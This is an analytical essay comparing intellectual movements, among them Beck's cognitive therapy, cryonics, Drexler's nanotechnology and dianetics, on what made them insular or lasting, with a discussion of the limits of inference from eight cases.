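Beck noticed that patients often had a very quick thought just before they felt sad, and he called these automatic thoughts. The therapist helps the patient notice one, write it down, and treat it as a claim that may be false. A woman who thinks "nobody at work wants to talk to me" might predict how many colleagues will greet her the next day, then count how many do. Beck took the structure of the sessions and the habit of measuring results from behavior therapy, so part of Skinner's influence reached patients through a therapist whose theory Skinner's followers rejected.

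Beck wanted other people to be able to repeat what he did. For each disorder he collected observations, built a questionnaire to measure the problem, wrote a treatment manual, and then ran a randomized trial. Researchers widely adopted his questionnaire for depression, the Beck Depression Inventory. By 1975 he and two colleagues had a manual for treating depression, and in 1979 he published a book-length manual with coauthors. A manual lets clinicians who never met Beck learn the method, and lets observers judge from a recording whether a therapist followed it.

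John Rush, one of Aaron Beck's residents, urged him to test cognitive therapy against imipramine, then a standard antidepressant. They randomly assigned 41 depressed outpatients, three quarters of them suicidal, to 12 weeks of one treatment or the other. In the results they published in 1977, 15 of the 19 therapy patients improved markedly or recovered, compared with 5 of the 22 drug patients. Eight people dropped out of the drug group and one out of the therapy group. Beck and Fleming (2021), in *A Brief History of Aaron T. Beck, MD, and Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, say that no talking therapy had beaten medication before. Both work for the institute Aaron Beck founded, and one is his daughter. The trial was very small and had no placebo group, and the therapy's inventor was one of its authors.

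### What independent trials left standing

A British trial in 1981 seemed to confirm the result, but a much larger American one did not. The National Institute of Mental Health organized the American trial at several sites and compared CBT with imipramine, a placebo, and another therapy. One analysis found that the drug worked better than CBT for severely depressed patients. The American Psychiatric Association relied on this trial alone for the advice about CBT in its 1993 depression guideline.

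Supporters responded with *Medications Versus Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Severely Depressed Outpatients* (1999), which pooled the original records of 169 severely depressed patients from the NIMH trial, the 1977 trial and two others. CBT did slightly better than medication, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Robert DeRubeis, one of the researchers, was a former student of Beck's, but the pooled records included the NIMH team's raw data, and the main measure was a depression scale with no ties to CBT. Beck's supporters defended the therapy by arguing only that it works about as well as medication, giving up his early claim that it works better.

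*Cognitive behavior therapy vs. control conditions, other psychotherapies, pharmacotherapies and combined treatment* (2023) pooled 409 trials of CBT for depression, with 52,702 patients. It reports effects as g, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, with positive values favoring CBT.

| CBT compared with | g |
|---|---|
| Usual care, waiting lists and other controls | 0.79 |
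| Other psychotherapies | 0.06 |
| Antidepressants, at the end of treatment | No significant difference |
| Antidepressants, 6 to 12 months later | 0.34 |

A g of 0.79 means the average CBT patient does better than about 79 percent of the control group. A g of 0.06 corresponds to about 52 percent, which is hardly any advantage, and this difference was not statistically significant in most checks. The later advantage over drugs rests on few trials. *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (2025), which covers 1,029 studies of all kinds of psychological treatment, reports a g of 0.73 for depression, close to the figure for CBT.

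The measured effect of cognitive behavior therapy (CBT) depends heavily on the control group. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (2025) covers 375 trials with 32,968 patients and found effect sizes from 0.31 in bipolar disorder to 1.27 in post-traumatic stress disorder. Effect sizes were above 0.94 in trials that compared CBT with a waiting list, and ranged from 0.22 to 1.13 in trials that compared it with usual care. *One therapy, many disorders*, National Elf Service's commentary on the study, notes signs of missing unfavorable results for several disorders. Correcting for the missing results made the effects smaller but left them significant.

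### Does it help to believe in the therapy?

Psychotherapy researchers often test the treatment they invented, teach or prefer. This preference is called allegiance. Therapists and patients always know which therapy they are using, so a researcher who favors one treatment may train its therapists better or assign the rival treatment to people who do not believe in it.

*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) covered 240 trials in 30 meta-analyses. It mainly counted a trial as allegiant if one of the trial's authors had developed the therapy or had trained or supervised the therapists. Effects were larger in allegiant trials by a ratio of 1.31, so a therapy that doubles the odds of improvement in other trials would multiply them by about 2.6 in allegiant ones. The ratio rose to 2.39 where the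 same person had developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. It was about 1 in trials that checked whether therapists followed the method, and 1.54 in trials that did not.

For CBT the ratio was only 1.07, indistinguishable from no effect. This probably reflects the field's manuals and its many trials by people who had no part in inventing it. But the reviewers had to leave out nine meta-analyses in which every trial was allegiant, and they compared therapies only with controls such as usual care, medication or a waiting list, not with one another. A favored therapy has the most to gain in head-to-head comparisons. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* describes an analysis of 79 such comparisons, in which allegiance was associated with better results mainly in poorly designed studies. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of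 the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (2025) reports that researchers often test humanistic therapies, which rely more on a supportive relationship than on technique, in weak versions run by people who prefer other therapies. Allegiance could easily account for an advantage as small as 0.06.

England's national therapy program was the largest test of CBT outside the founder's circle, although it had no control group. By the time Beck and Fleming wrote, it had trained more than 10,500 clinicians in CBT and other tested therapies, and more than half a million people a year completed a course. About 51 percent of them no longer met the program's threshold for illness. Some would have recovered anyway, but no movement could have run a service of that size with loyal members alone.

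Beck could not control who used the name "cognitive behavior therapy." In 2006 he complained that people applied it to treatments that were "essentially behavioral in theory." Freud and Rand's heirs had made similar complaints about their own labels and had tried to control who used them. Beck's therapy kept spreading, mixed with other people's techniques, and his reputation did not suffer.

### University posts and grants

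Skinner and Beck also had university salaries, which Korzybski, Hubbard and Rand lacked. Skinner was a professor for most of his career, and Beck joined the University of Pennsylvania in the 1950s. In 1962, soon after the analysts turned Beck away for the second time, NIMH declined to renew the grant for his depression study. He took a sabbatical that was meant to last one year but lasted five, and he worked out cognitive therapy at home. When he came back, the university also supplied the people he needed. Rosner finds that the therapy caught on only in the mid-1970s, with residents and postdoctoral fellows a generation younger than Beck who had no memory of the old psychoanalytic culture.

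Karen Horney is a useful comparison because Beck said in 1990 that cognitive therapy was consistent with her ideas and Adler's. Like Beck, she denied that instinctual drives explain neurosis and lost her standing among analysts. She had bestsellers and her own institute, but no research grants or department full of residents, and nobody ran trials of her therapy. She also died in 1952, before federal money for psychiatric research had grown very far, so her career differed from Beck's in timing as well as in employer.

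But plenty of psychoanalysts had posts and grants too. Marvin Stein, Beck's closest friend, built the first psychiatry laboratory at Pennsylvania. David Shakow, at NIMH, spent millions of government dollars filming a complete psychoanalysis, then gave up because he concluded that it was too difficult to study experimentally. Rosner says that most of the experimentally minded analysts would not change the theory when their results gave them reason to. These analysts had much the same resources as Beck but produced much less lasting science, which suggests that money matters mostly when a researcher has a procedure that can fail and is willing to accept the failure. Dianetics had such a procedure and did fail, so a testable claim helps only if it is at least partly true.

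Albert Ellis, whose therapy owed something to Korzybski, is the closest example of what a good method can achieve without a university. He developed his version of cognitive therapy in private practice and at his own institute in New York before Beck published his. In the 1970s, behavior therapists borrowed Ellis's techniques, which survive in CBT. Most of the research and credit went to Beck, who had a university department, federal grants and a treatment manual written for trials.

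## How did cryonics and molecular nanotechnology fare with established scientists?

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology mostly failed to persuade scientists in neighboring fields that their promised technologies were plausible. They depended on persuasion because the technologies might take decades or centuries to arrive, so no trial could settle their main claims. A cognitive therapist, by contrast, can count recovered patients within a few months. Muehlhauser chose to study both movements partly because they resembled early work on risks from advanced AI, which also concerned a technology that did not yet exist.

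### Freezing the dead

Robert Ettinger argued in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) that people should have their bodies frozen at death, because future doctors might be able to repair both the freezing damage and whatever killed them. Cryonicists froze the first two people in 1966 and 1967. They fill the body with protective chemicals, cool it, and store it in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, which someone must keep replenishing until medicine can repair the damage.

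Some early cryonics societies failed within a few years. According to *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (Shoffstall, 2016), the Cryonics Society of New York collapsed in 1974. In 1979, nine abandoned bodies were found thawed and decomposed in the California society's crypt at a Chatsworth cemetery. By 2017, cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people.

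Cryobiologists, who study what low temperatures do to living tissue, were not all hostile to cryonics at first. The most detailed history of the conflict is *Cold War* (1991) by Mike Darwin, a leading cryonicist who warns readers that he writes as one of the war's "generals." In 1968 the New York cryonics society had to freeze its first patient without warning, and the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe gave one of its officers practical advice by phone. Rowe later liked to say that believing in revival was like believing you could turn hamburger back into a cow. Armand Karow, who studied the freezing of rat hearts, accepted a grant from the same society and wrote a column for its newsletter. By about 1970, colleagues had pressed him and the other cryobiologists on a cryonics advisory board to resign. He told Darwin that he had lost a place on the editorial board of the field's journal because of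 his association with cryonics.

In 1982 members of the Society for Cryobiology voted by a large majority for new bylaws, one of which let the board refuse or expel anyone who practiced or promoted freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them. The Society's *Bylaws* (1995) confirm the wording, which a blogger researching *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* in 2010 found only on the website of Alcor, a cryonics company.

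Other parts of Darwin's account are harder to check, such as his report that the Society's president threatened a manufacturer with a boycott unless it stopped selling storage vessels to cryonicists. His source was an anonymous manager at the company. Shoffstall is an outsider, but he too relied on private archives that cryonicists opened to him. Cryobiologists do not seem to have written a history of their own, so the evidence for why they opposed cryonics comes mostly from letters Darwin quotes.

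### The cryobiologists' reasons

In about 1986 Peter Mazur, a director of the Society for Cryobiology, told its lawyer that he thought cryonics had no scientific validity and that association with it would damage cryobiologists' careers and drive away younger members. He also thought it mattered that cryonicists charged their clients. These are good reasons for a professional body to keep its distance from people who sell an unproven service.

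The objections to cryonics are weaker reasons for refusing research by cryonicists. Mazur wrote that the hardest cases were people whose work was "adequate scientifically" but who belonged to cryonics organizations. In 1985 the board voted 10–0, with one abstention, not to publish two abstracts by cryonicists. The abstracts were about cooling dogs and replacing their blood, which Darwin says had nothing to do with cryonics. The minutes, as he quotes them, give only one reason, that publication would harm the Society, and mention no flaw in the research. Four years later the Society's vice president said on television that reviewers had found the work unscientific. He also denied that the Society had a rule against cryonicists, which was true only in that the bylaw allowed the board to exclude them but did not require it to.

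Some cryobiologists objected to the goal as well as the methods. Harold Meryman, the Society's president when it adopted the bylaw, had written in 1978 that he found the goal of freezing humans "deeply disturbing." Darwin concluded from remarks like this that most cryobiologists did not want cryonics to work. He also accused them of ignorance and of envying its press coverage. He may have been right about some of them, but scientists who dreaded human freezing could still be right that it doesn't work.

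Darwin had the better argument on at least one technical point. In a 1990 television debate, Alan Trounson, an expert on freezing embryos, said that ice forms inside frozen patients' cells and destroys them. Darwin answered that this happens only when cells cool quickly, because during slow cooling water leaves the cells and freezes outside them. He could cite a review by Mazur, who did not support cryonics, which put the threshold for ice forming inside embryos at about 3°C a minute. Cryonicists cooled their patients at about 0.06°C a minute. But cells without ice inside them can still die of other damage, and Darwin's argument does not show that a frozen brain keeps a person's memories or that anyone could ever repair it.

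Experiments might have narrowed the disagreement. In 1974 the cryobiologist Jerome Sherman offered to measure how well the cryonicists' methods worked and to look for better ones. They turned him down because they could not afford the research.

The Society dropped the bylaw in December 2017. The next year it recognized people's freedom to decide what happens to their bodies, but it called preserving bodies for later revival "an act of speculation or hope, not science." It noted that nobody yet knows how to revive a whole mammal preserved this way. *Cryonics* (2018), Alcor's magazine, reported that the Society was "No Longer Openly Hostile."

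Defenders of cryonics now base part of their case on nanorobots, another technology that has not been built. In *The case for cryonics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2015) argues that cryonics has a small but non-negligible chance of working, partly because of what such robots might do in the future.

### Drexler and Smalley

The idea of such robots owes much to K. Eric Drexler, who published the basic idea in a scientific journal in 1981 and described "assemblers" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). These machines would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where the designer wants. Enough assemblers could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Drexler expected pollution-free production and far longer lives, but he also warned that self-copying machines could threaten life on Earth, and he cofounded the Foresight Institute to help society prepare. In 1992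 he turned his doctoral thesis into a technical book, *Nanosystems*.

His best-known critic, Richard Smalley, had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules made of carbon. Smalley said that reading *Engines of Creation* had drawn him into nanotechnology, but in 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. The two men debated this in four letters, which Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced for a chemists' magazine:

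1. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need fingers to control each atom, and that such fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler objected that he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, do without them.
2. Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they work only in water, where they cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. He asked what chemistry an assembler would use.
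3. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would bring molecules together without a liquid. A molecule's atoms stay bonded to their neighbors, so the machine only has to control where molecules meet, and it prevents most unwanted reactions by keeping them apart the rest of the time.
4. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. To get the right one, an assembler would need something much like an enzyme, and therefore a liquid. He thought that very few reactions would work reliably Drexler's way.

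By the end, the dispute was mainly about how many useful reactions a machine can produce just by positioning molecules. Experiments could answer this, but Drexler relied on calculations and Smalley on general knowledge of how molecules react. Even so, Smalley took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an implicit concession, while the Foresight Institute held that Smalley had conceded the central issue by accepting that assemblers need no fingers.

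The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, observed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against his proposal since *Nanosystems*. That is weak evidence for the proposal, because a design that nobody tries to build has few chances to fail. Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and a committee of the US National Research Council published one in 2006. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what the systems he proposed could achieve, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

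### Who got the money and the name

Smalley also worried that talk of dangerous machines would cost nanotechnology its public support. He had campaigned for a national research program, and the US National Nanotechnology Initiative was running by 2001, though Muehlhauser dates it to 2003, when President George W. Bush signed a law authorizing it. Muehlhauser says the initiative largely excluded Drexler and favored more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. According to The New Atlantis, lawmakers thought they were investing in Drexler's kind of machine, while the industry had more modest products in mind, such as stain-resistant pants.

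Drexler also lost control of the word "nanotechnology." He said he had introduced it in the 1980s, though MIT Technology Review credits a Japanese researcher with coining it. By 2003 so many people used it for other work that Drexler was calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing." Aaron Beck had lost control of a name too, but most of the people who took it up were practicing some version of his therapy, whereas most of the scientists who took up "nanotechnology" were not trying to build assemblers.

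Researchers have since built impressive structures and machines at this scale. In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment describe how Ned Seeman spent about 20 years learning to make structures out of DNA. In the 2000s others joined him, folding DNA into chosen shapes and making DNA "walkers" that move along a track. Three chemists shared the 2016 Nobel Prize for making molecules with controllable moving parts. Drexler had suggested in 2003 that molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid could be a first step toward his factories. But in *Investigating how technology-focused academic fields become self-sustaining* (2021), Snodin and Kinniment judged that not even an early prototype of an assembler existed as of 2020.

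### Did the advocates bring it on themselves?

Muehlhauser thinks both movements may have stunted their own growth. They sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and the press coverage annoyed scientists who felt that ideas without evidence were getting more attention than their own research. Some scientists also wrongly suspected that the movements were well funded. Advocates then spoke dismissively of cryobiology and chemistry, the fields most likely to supply them with researchers and funding, and scientists in those fields responded by shutting them out. In Frickel and Gross's terms, the advocates framed their ideas badly for the people they most needed to win over.

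He calls his claims "merely my rough impressions" from sources he read or skimmed, and says he looked into these cases less thoroughly than the growth of bioethics. He also allows that doubts about whether the technologies could work might entirely explain their slow growth. His examples of how cryobiologists excluded cryonicists come from a cryonicist's history, and the one chapter he recommends on the subject is Darwin's, so he and Darwin are not independent sources.

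Darwin's dates also fit the theory imperfectly. He says cryonicists answered criticism mildly until the mid-1970s and became aggressive only in the mid-1980s, after the Society had voted to exclude them. He may be flattering his own side, but the cryobiologists' letters do not complain much about insults either. Several cryobiologists told cryonicists they would have no objection to them if they stopped freezing people and funded basic research instead. Publicity did matter, since one leading researcher complained that the press ignored his work in favor of "the macabre lunacy of the cadaver freezers." But cryobiologists were probably angriest that cryonicists were already selling the service. Drexler had no product to sell and published a journal article before his popular book, so Muehlhauser's pattern fits him less well too.

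Popular writing doesn't always hold a movement back. Muehlhauser's own report describes how the economist Friedrich Hayek reached a mass audience in 1945, when *Reader's Digest* condensed one of his books. Hayek then spent decades cultivating academics, and his free-market ideas became very influential, though Muehlhauser gives much of the credit to businesses that stood to benefit. In bioethics, philosophers and theologians succeeded partly because American doctors had neglected the subject. Cryonicists and Drexler's followers, by contrast, were making claims about matters that cryobiologists and chemists already studied.

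### Twenty-nine factors, ten fields

Snodin and Kinniment looked for such patterns more systematically. They studied when a field that aims to develop a technology becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it can attract money and experts without depending on a few particular people or funders. They chose ten fields, including fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines and Drexler's, which they called atomically precise manufacturing. Cryonics was not among them. For each year of a field's history, in most cases from 1920 to 2020, they recorded which of 29 factors were present, such as a prestigious advocate, early prototypes and funding that tolerates failure. They then judged when, if ever, the field had become self-sustaining.

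Eight of the ten fields had become self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years (range 5 to 63). A field with fewer than 13 factors was unlikely to become self-sustaining the next year, and one with more than 20 was potentially quite likely to. In the two decades before becoming self-sustaining, fields typically gained funding, practical designs, prototypes and a network of researchers. Many became self-sustaining without a prestigious advocate or public awareness of the technology.

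The two fields that never became self-sustaining were Drexler's molecular nanotechnology and a program to repair the damage of aging. Both had received at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) for a decade or more from funders who accepted a high risk of failure, so money alone was not enough. Neither had an early prototype or freedom from pushback by mainstream scientists, both of which all eight successful fields had when they became self-sustaining.

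These two factors are probably related, since scientists have more reason to doubt a machine when nobody can show them a piece of it. The sample is also tiny, and Snodin says he and Kinniment may have known about the two failures only through communities that like ambitious, unpopular technologies. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each field, mostly using Wikipedia and web searches. The same person recorded a field's factors and decided when it became self-sustaining, which could make the factors seem more closely linked to success than they were. Snodin does not claim that any factor caused a field to succeed.

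The history of RNA vaccines shows how a field can recover from doubt. Research stalled in the mid-1990s because the injections had deadly side effects in animals, and many scientists thought the approach was a dead end. Two researchers kept working on the problem for about a decade and published a way around it in 2005. Companies soon became interested.

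## Which features went with insularity, and which with lasting contribution?

Snodin and Kinniment recorded which of 29 factors were present in ten technologies, and the table below does something similar, more roughly, for seven features of the eight movements. Cognitive therapy and behavior analysis come first because they left methods that many outsiders still use. Psychoanalysis left some, mainly shorter therapies and Bowlby's work on attachment. The other five, listed in no particular order, left little that outside researchers or clinicians rely on. The columns are ordered from left to right by how closely each feature goes with lasting contribution, starting with the closest.

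| Movement | Procedures usable by non-believers | Outside tests | University posts | Income from training or members | Critics explained away | Doctrine open to revision | Who certifies members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive therapy | Yes: manual, questionnaire | Yes: many trials | Yes | Little: mostly grants, salaries | Rarely | Yes: dropped claim to beat drugs | Universities, health services |
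| Behavior analysis | Yes: schedules, functional analysis | Yes: mixed results in autism | Yes | Little: mostly salaries, clinical work | Rarely | Yes, slowly | Universities; own board since 1998 |
| Psychoanalysis | Some: shorter therapies | Late, and mainly of the therapy | Some, but training stayed outside | Yes: training analyses | Yes, as resistant | By Freud; others had to leave | Its own institutes |
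| Molecular nanotechnology | No: designs only | One review, inconclusive | Few | Little: outside funders | Rarely: Drexler argued chemistry | Yes: no fixed text | Nobody |
| General semantics | Yes, but benefit unproven | None | None of its own | Yes: seminars, dues | Sometimes, as undertrained | Yes, in principle | Nobody, formally |
| Objectivism | No: mostly philosophy | Hardly possible | A few philosophers | Lecture fees at first, later donors | Yes, as evading reality | Not in the main branch | The Institute, informally |
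| Cryonics | No: nobody revived | None of revival | None of its own | Yes: clients' fees | Sometimes, as envious | Yes: no fixed text | Nobody |
| Dianetics | Yes, but failed tests | Yes: failed both | None | Yes: auditing, courses | Yes: attacks on critics | By Hubbard | The church |

Judging by whom their members read and cite, psychoanalysis, dianetics, Objectivism and behavior analysis were insular. The other four movements were less so. Cognitive therapists compared their results with other people's trials, Drexler debated a Nobel laureate in a chemists' magazine, English and speech teachers taught general semantics, and cryonicists submitted work to a scientific society that shut them out. Only cognitive therapy among these four left a large body of useful work, while among the insular four, behavior analysis did and psychoanalysis did in part. In this small group, insularity alone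 hardly predicted whether a movement's work would last.

### Procedures, tests and posts

Outsiders rarely adopt a whole doctrine, so it matters whether they can borrow part of it. Pharmacologists used Skinner's schedules of reinforcement without adopting his philosophy, and clinicians could follow Beck's manual without joining his circle. Psychoanalysts made this difficult by requiring a long personal analysis first.

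This feature nearly restates the outcome, since a lasting contribution is by definition something outsiders use. It is fairer to ask whether a non-believer could have used the procedure when it was new. General semantics and dianetics both meet that condition, because anyone can write "student₁" and Hubbard's book told readers how to audit one another. But a procedure also has to work, and no independent study showed that general semantics helped people, while dianetics failed its tests.

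Outside tests help show which procedures work. Boudry, Blancke and Pigliucci (2014), in *What makes weird beliefs thrive?*, say that scientists are as biased as other people and rarely refute their own favorite hypotheses. But rivals are happy to try, and scientific institutions give them reasons to, so errors can come to light even if nobody is impartial. Without that pressure, a doctrine can spread because it appeals to people's intuitions.

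Outside tests seem to improve a movement only if someone the movement depends on takes the results seriously. Outsiders tested Dianetics within a few years of its founding, but little changed and its members kept paying. In cognitive therapy, a disappointing trial shaped a national guideline, and Beck's supporters ended up making a smaller claim.

University posts may help for a similar reason, because they put members near people who disagree with them. *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* (Collins, 2002) draws on the author's comparison of philosophers across Western and Asian history, which found that disputes were calmest where rivals depended on the same employers. In Islamic Spain in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, Muslim and Jewish scholars served at the same small courts, and their networks crossed religious lines. In ninth-century Baghdad, by contrast, scholars who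 taught the traditions about Muhammad controlled careers in law, so they could hold out against the rationalist theologians the caliph supported, and the quarrel turned violent.

Academic posts alone do not prevent insularity. Collins describes three schools of philosophy in late medieval Europe that each came to control their own universities and kept opponents out of the professorships. Their criticisms of one another were acute but had no effect. A post is probably more useful in a department that also employs people who think the movement is wrong. Even then, most of the experimentally minded psychoanalysts kept a theory that their results contradicted. Albert Ellis, by contrast, developed a useful therapy outside a university.

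### Money, critics and certification

Of the five movements that made little lasting contribution, all but molecular nanotechnology drew money from their own members or clients at some stage. Collins argues that a school with its own secure income can survive any amount of criticism. The four main philosophical schools of Hellenistic Greece owned property and had a steady income, and for centuries they kept up the same disputes without giving up their basic positions.

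But psychoanalysts also lived partly on training fees, and their movement made a larger lasting contribution than the nanotechnology movement did. Donations don't guarantee scrutiny either, as the Ayn Rand Institute shows. Scrutiny depends on whether funders would notice bad work and stop paying, and a movement can avoid that check in other ways than by selling courses to its members.

Explaining critics away by their motives is more closely associated with insularity than with a lack of lasting work. Followers did it routinely in psychoanalysis, dianetics and Objectivism, three of the four insular movements, and much less in behavior analysis. It probably leads to insularity because members stop reading people whose motives they think they already understand. Answering critics on substance did not guarantee lasting work, since Drexler met Smalley's chemical objections with chemical arguments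 and still has no assembler.

If Collins is right, jealousy may be common among a founder's critics, as founders suspect. There are more good ideas than places at the center of attention, so some able people lose out, and he suggests that those who aimed highest become the most bitter about their successful rivals. Schopenhauer attacked Hegel most fiercely while Hegel's lectures were popular and his own were failing. But Collins adds that such critics are not insincere.

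Members' freedom to revise the doctrine mattered less than the quarrels over it suggest. Korzybski expected others to supersede his work, and general semantics faded anyway. Being free to change a doctrine helps little unless someone produces results that give members a reason to change it. A ban on revision does more harm, because members are then expected to ignore such results.

Certification is the feature least associated with lasting work. Psychoanalytic institutes, the Church of Scientology and the Ayn Rand Institute all decided who counted as a member in good standing, and all three movements were insular. Certification and insularity are linked partly by definition, since insularity includes members certifying one another. But insularity can also come before formal certification. In behavior analysis, Skinner's followers started their own journal in 1958, forty years before the Behavior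 Analyst Certification Board began to certify practitioners, so the board cannot have caused their habit of citing one another.

### Are splits a warning sign?

Psychoanalysis, general semantics and Objectivism all had bitter splits, but Collins's history suggests that splits are usually not signs of bad intellectual health. He summarizes the pattern as "strong positions split, weak positions unite." In creative periods he always found at least two rival positions, more often three or more, and rarely as many as six. When one position dominated alone, he found stagnation.

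His explanation is about careers. A school that has just won jobs and readers has room for several leaders, and each needs to differ from the others to be noticed. The circle around Jean-Paul Sartre, for example, became the center of French intellectual life after the Second World War and soon broke up. He expects the sharpest breaks from pupils of famous teachers, because they risk seeming unoriginal and have the most to gain from independence. Schools that are losing their income, by contrast, tend to set aside old quarrels and merge.

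A movement can grow after a split, and a merger can be a sign of trouble. In general semantics, the Society grew about fivefold after Hayakawa and Korzybski fell out, and it merged with the Institute only when it had run out of money. Psychoanalysis also spread widely after Adler and Jung left.

Collins studied mostly philosophers and sets aside the question of how natural scientists reach agreement, so his pattern may not hold where experiments can settle a dispute. What happens after a split is a better warning sign than the split itself, because the movement keeps the criticism of those who left if they still publish where the remaining members read them.

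### How little eight cases can prove

By the count above, four of the eight movements were insular and four were not. A feature shared by four of the eight but unrelated to insularity would still separate the two groups perfectly about 3 percent of the time by chance. There are 70 ways to choose four movements from eight, and only two of them, the insular group and the other group, give a perfect separation.

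The apparent evidence from a perfect split between the four insular movements and the four others disappears with one exception on each side. If a feature were assigned at random to four of the eight movements, there would be 70 equally likely arrangements. In 16 of them (4 × 4), three insular movements and one other would have the feature, and in another 16 the pattern would be reversed. With the 2 perfect splits, that makes 34 in 70, or about a 49 percent chance of a split at least this uneven.

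Trying many features makes even a perfect separation less impressive. If a researcher tries ten independent features, the chance that at least one of them separates the groups perfectly by luck is

1 − (68/70)¹⁰ ≈ 0.25

With the seven features in the table, the chance that at least one fits by luck is about 18 percent. The exact figure is uncertain because the features are not independent. For example, a movement with university posts is more likely to face outside tests. The risk is greater for combinations of features, because seven yes-or-no features make 128 possible profiles and there are only eight movements, so some combination will almost always fit.

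The coding of a single entry can also change the result. Certification comes closest to separating the insular four from the rest. If the behavior analysts' board counts, the separation is perfect, which would happen by luck 3 percent of the time. If the board doesn't count because it came so late, only three movements have certification, and all three are insular. Luck would put all three in the same group 14 percent of the time (8 in 56). Both ways of counting are defensible, and anyone who chooses between them after seeing the table may prefer the neater pattern.

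Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that honest researchers run into this problem without knowing it. A researcher may do only one analysis, but if different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable analysis, the usual probabilities no longer apply. One example is a study that connected men's arm size with their views on redistributing wealth. In the American sample, the effect became significant after the researchers removed two survey items they judged unreliable, which was a sensible reason, but the decision depended on the data.

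Hindsight also biases the table, because everyone who fills it in knows that cognitive therapy succeeded and dianetics did not. When Beck's followers gave up a claim after a disappointing trial, coders count it as openness to revision. If the therapy had later collapsed, they might have counted the same episode as shifting the goalposts. A coder in 1955, knowing only the early record, might well have ranked dianetics above psychoanalysis on outside tests.

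### Why one exception does not settle it

Every feature in the table has a counterexample, but a feature can matter without having the same effect in every case. Researchers who compare a few cases often use rules from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, which look for the one circumstance that all the successes share and all the failures lack. In *Small N's and big conclusions*, Lieberson lists the assumptions these comparisons require: causes always produce their effects, the researcher measures everything without error, each outcome has only one cause, and causes do not interact. None of these assumptions is plausible for movements of ideas. Outside tests, for example, seem to have helped only where someone acted on them.

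Theda Skocpol argued that foreign threats contribute to social revolutions, and the political scientist Barbara Geddes used a wider set of countries to question the link. In *Quality Meets Quantity*, Sekhon found that Geddes's evidence counts against Skocpol only if threats are supposed to be necessary or sufficient for revolution. The same data support the weaker claim that threats make revolution more likely. Similarly, Ellis's success outside a university does not refute the idea that university posts help. Testing that idea would require comparing how often movements with and without posts leave lasting work, and eight cases are too few to estimate either rate.

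Adding more movements of the same kind would not necessarily help. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) examined the popular theory that poor countries grow faster when governments suppress labor unions. Its supporters had mostly studied fast-growing countries such as Taiwan and South Korea. Geddes scored labor repression in each country from 1 to 4. Differences in repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth among seven East Asian countries, but only 7 percent in a much wider sample of developing countries, where more repression went with slightly slower growth.

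The East Asian sample misled people because the whole region was growing unusually fast. The eight movements have a similar problem, since all but psychoanalysis took shape in the United States between the 1930s and the 1980s, and people still remember all of them. Features that seem to matter among famous American movements may not matter elsewhere.

### Did insularity come first?

The argument so far has mostly treated insularity as a cause of what a movement produces, but failure can also make a movement insular. Outsiders are the first to leave when a program disappoints, since they have the least invested in it. The believers who remain have only one another to read, cite and teach. A researcher who studies the movement later will find a closed group with no results and may conclude that insularity caused the failure.

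Universities excluded psychoanalysis, journals turned down experiments by Skinner's followers, and cryobiologists voted to keep cryonicists out, so the members of these movements did not simply choose isolation.

Collins offers indirect support. He describes how Buddhist philosophers in medieval India combined the doctrines of long-rival schools as their monastic universities were losing support. This shows a weakening group uniting, but not one that stops listening to outsiders, and Collins thinks these late syntheses were often brilliant.

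A movement's success can also produce features that look like causes of that success. Universities hire people who teach cognitive therapy because it works, so counting such posts today would overstate how much they helped the therapy succeed. Beck himself, however, joined the University of Pennsylvania before he developed the therapy, so his post cannot have been a reward for it.

A third possibility is that a movement's subject explains both its insularity and its lasting contribution. Researchers who study pigeons or depressed patients can quickly find out what is useful, while cryonicists cannot. If this is the main cause, an open, self-critical cryonics movement with university posts would have achieved little more than the real one. But the subject cannot explain everything, since the claims of dianetics were also quick to test.

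### What a proper sample would look like

Larger studies of related questions suggest how to do better. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) compared how much 83 nineteenth-century American communes demanded of their members with how long each commune lasted. The results partly supported the theory that costly demands help a group survive. The study measured survival rather than the quality of ideas, but its method suits the problem because it includes communes that closed early.

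In *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023) followed 56,540 terms that first appeared in scientific articles from 1993 onward, including many that never caught on, through 38 million articles. For each term and year, they measured the share of possible collaborations among its authors that had taken place in the past decade. An increase of one standard deviation in this share went with 15 percent fewer articles using the term the following year. Terms used by the same authors year after year appeared in only about 2 percent more articles. Consistently using a term with the same established concepts went with 53 percent more articles.

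These figures suggest that a tight group of collaborators limits an idea's spread, and that a stable meaning helps it more than loyal champions do. But they are correlations, and they measure how much an idea is used, not whether it is true. Measuring the collaborators one year and the articles the next helps a little to establish which came first, but it does not rule out reverse causation, because an idea that outsiders have already rejected will be left with its original team.

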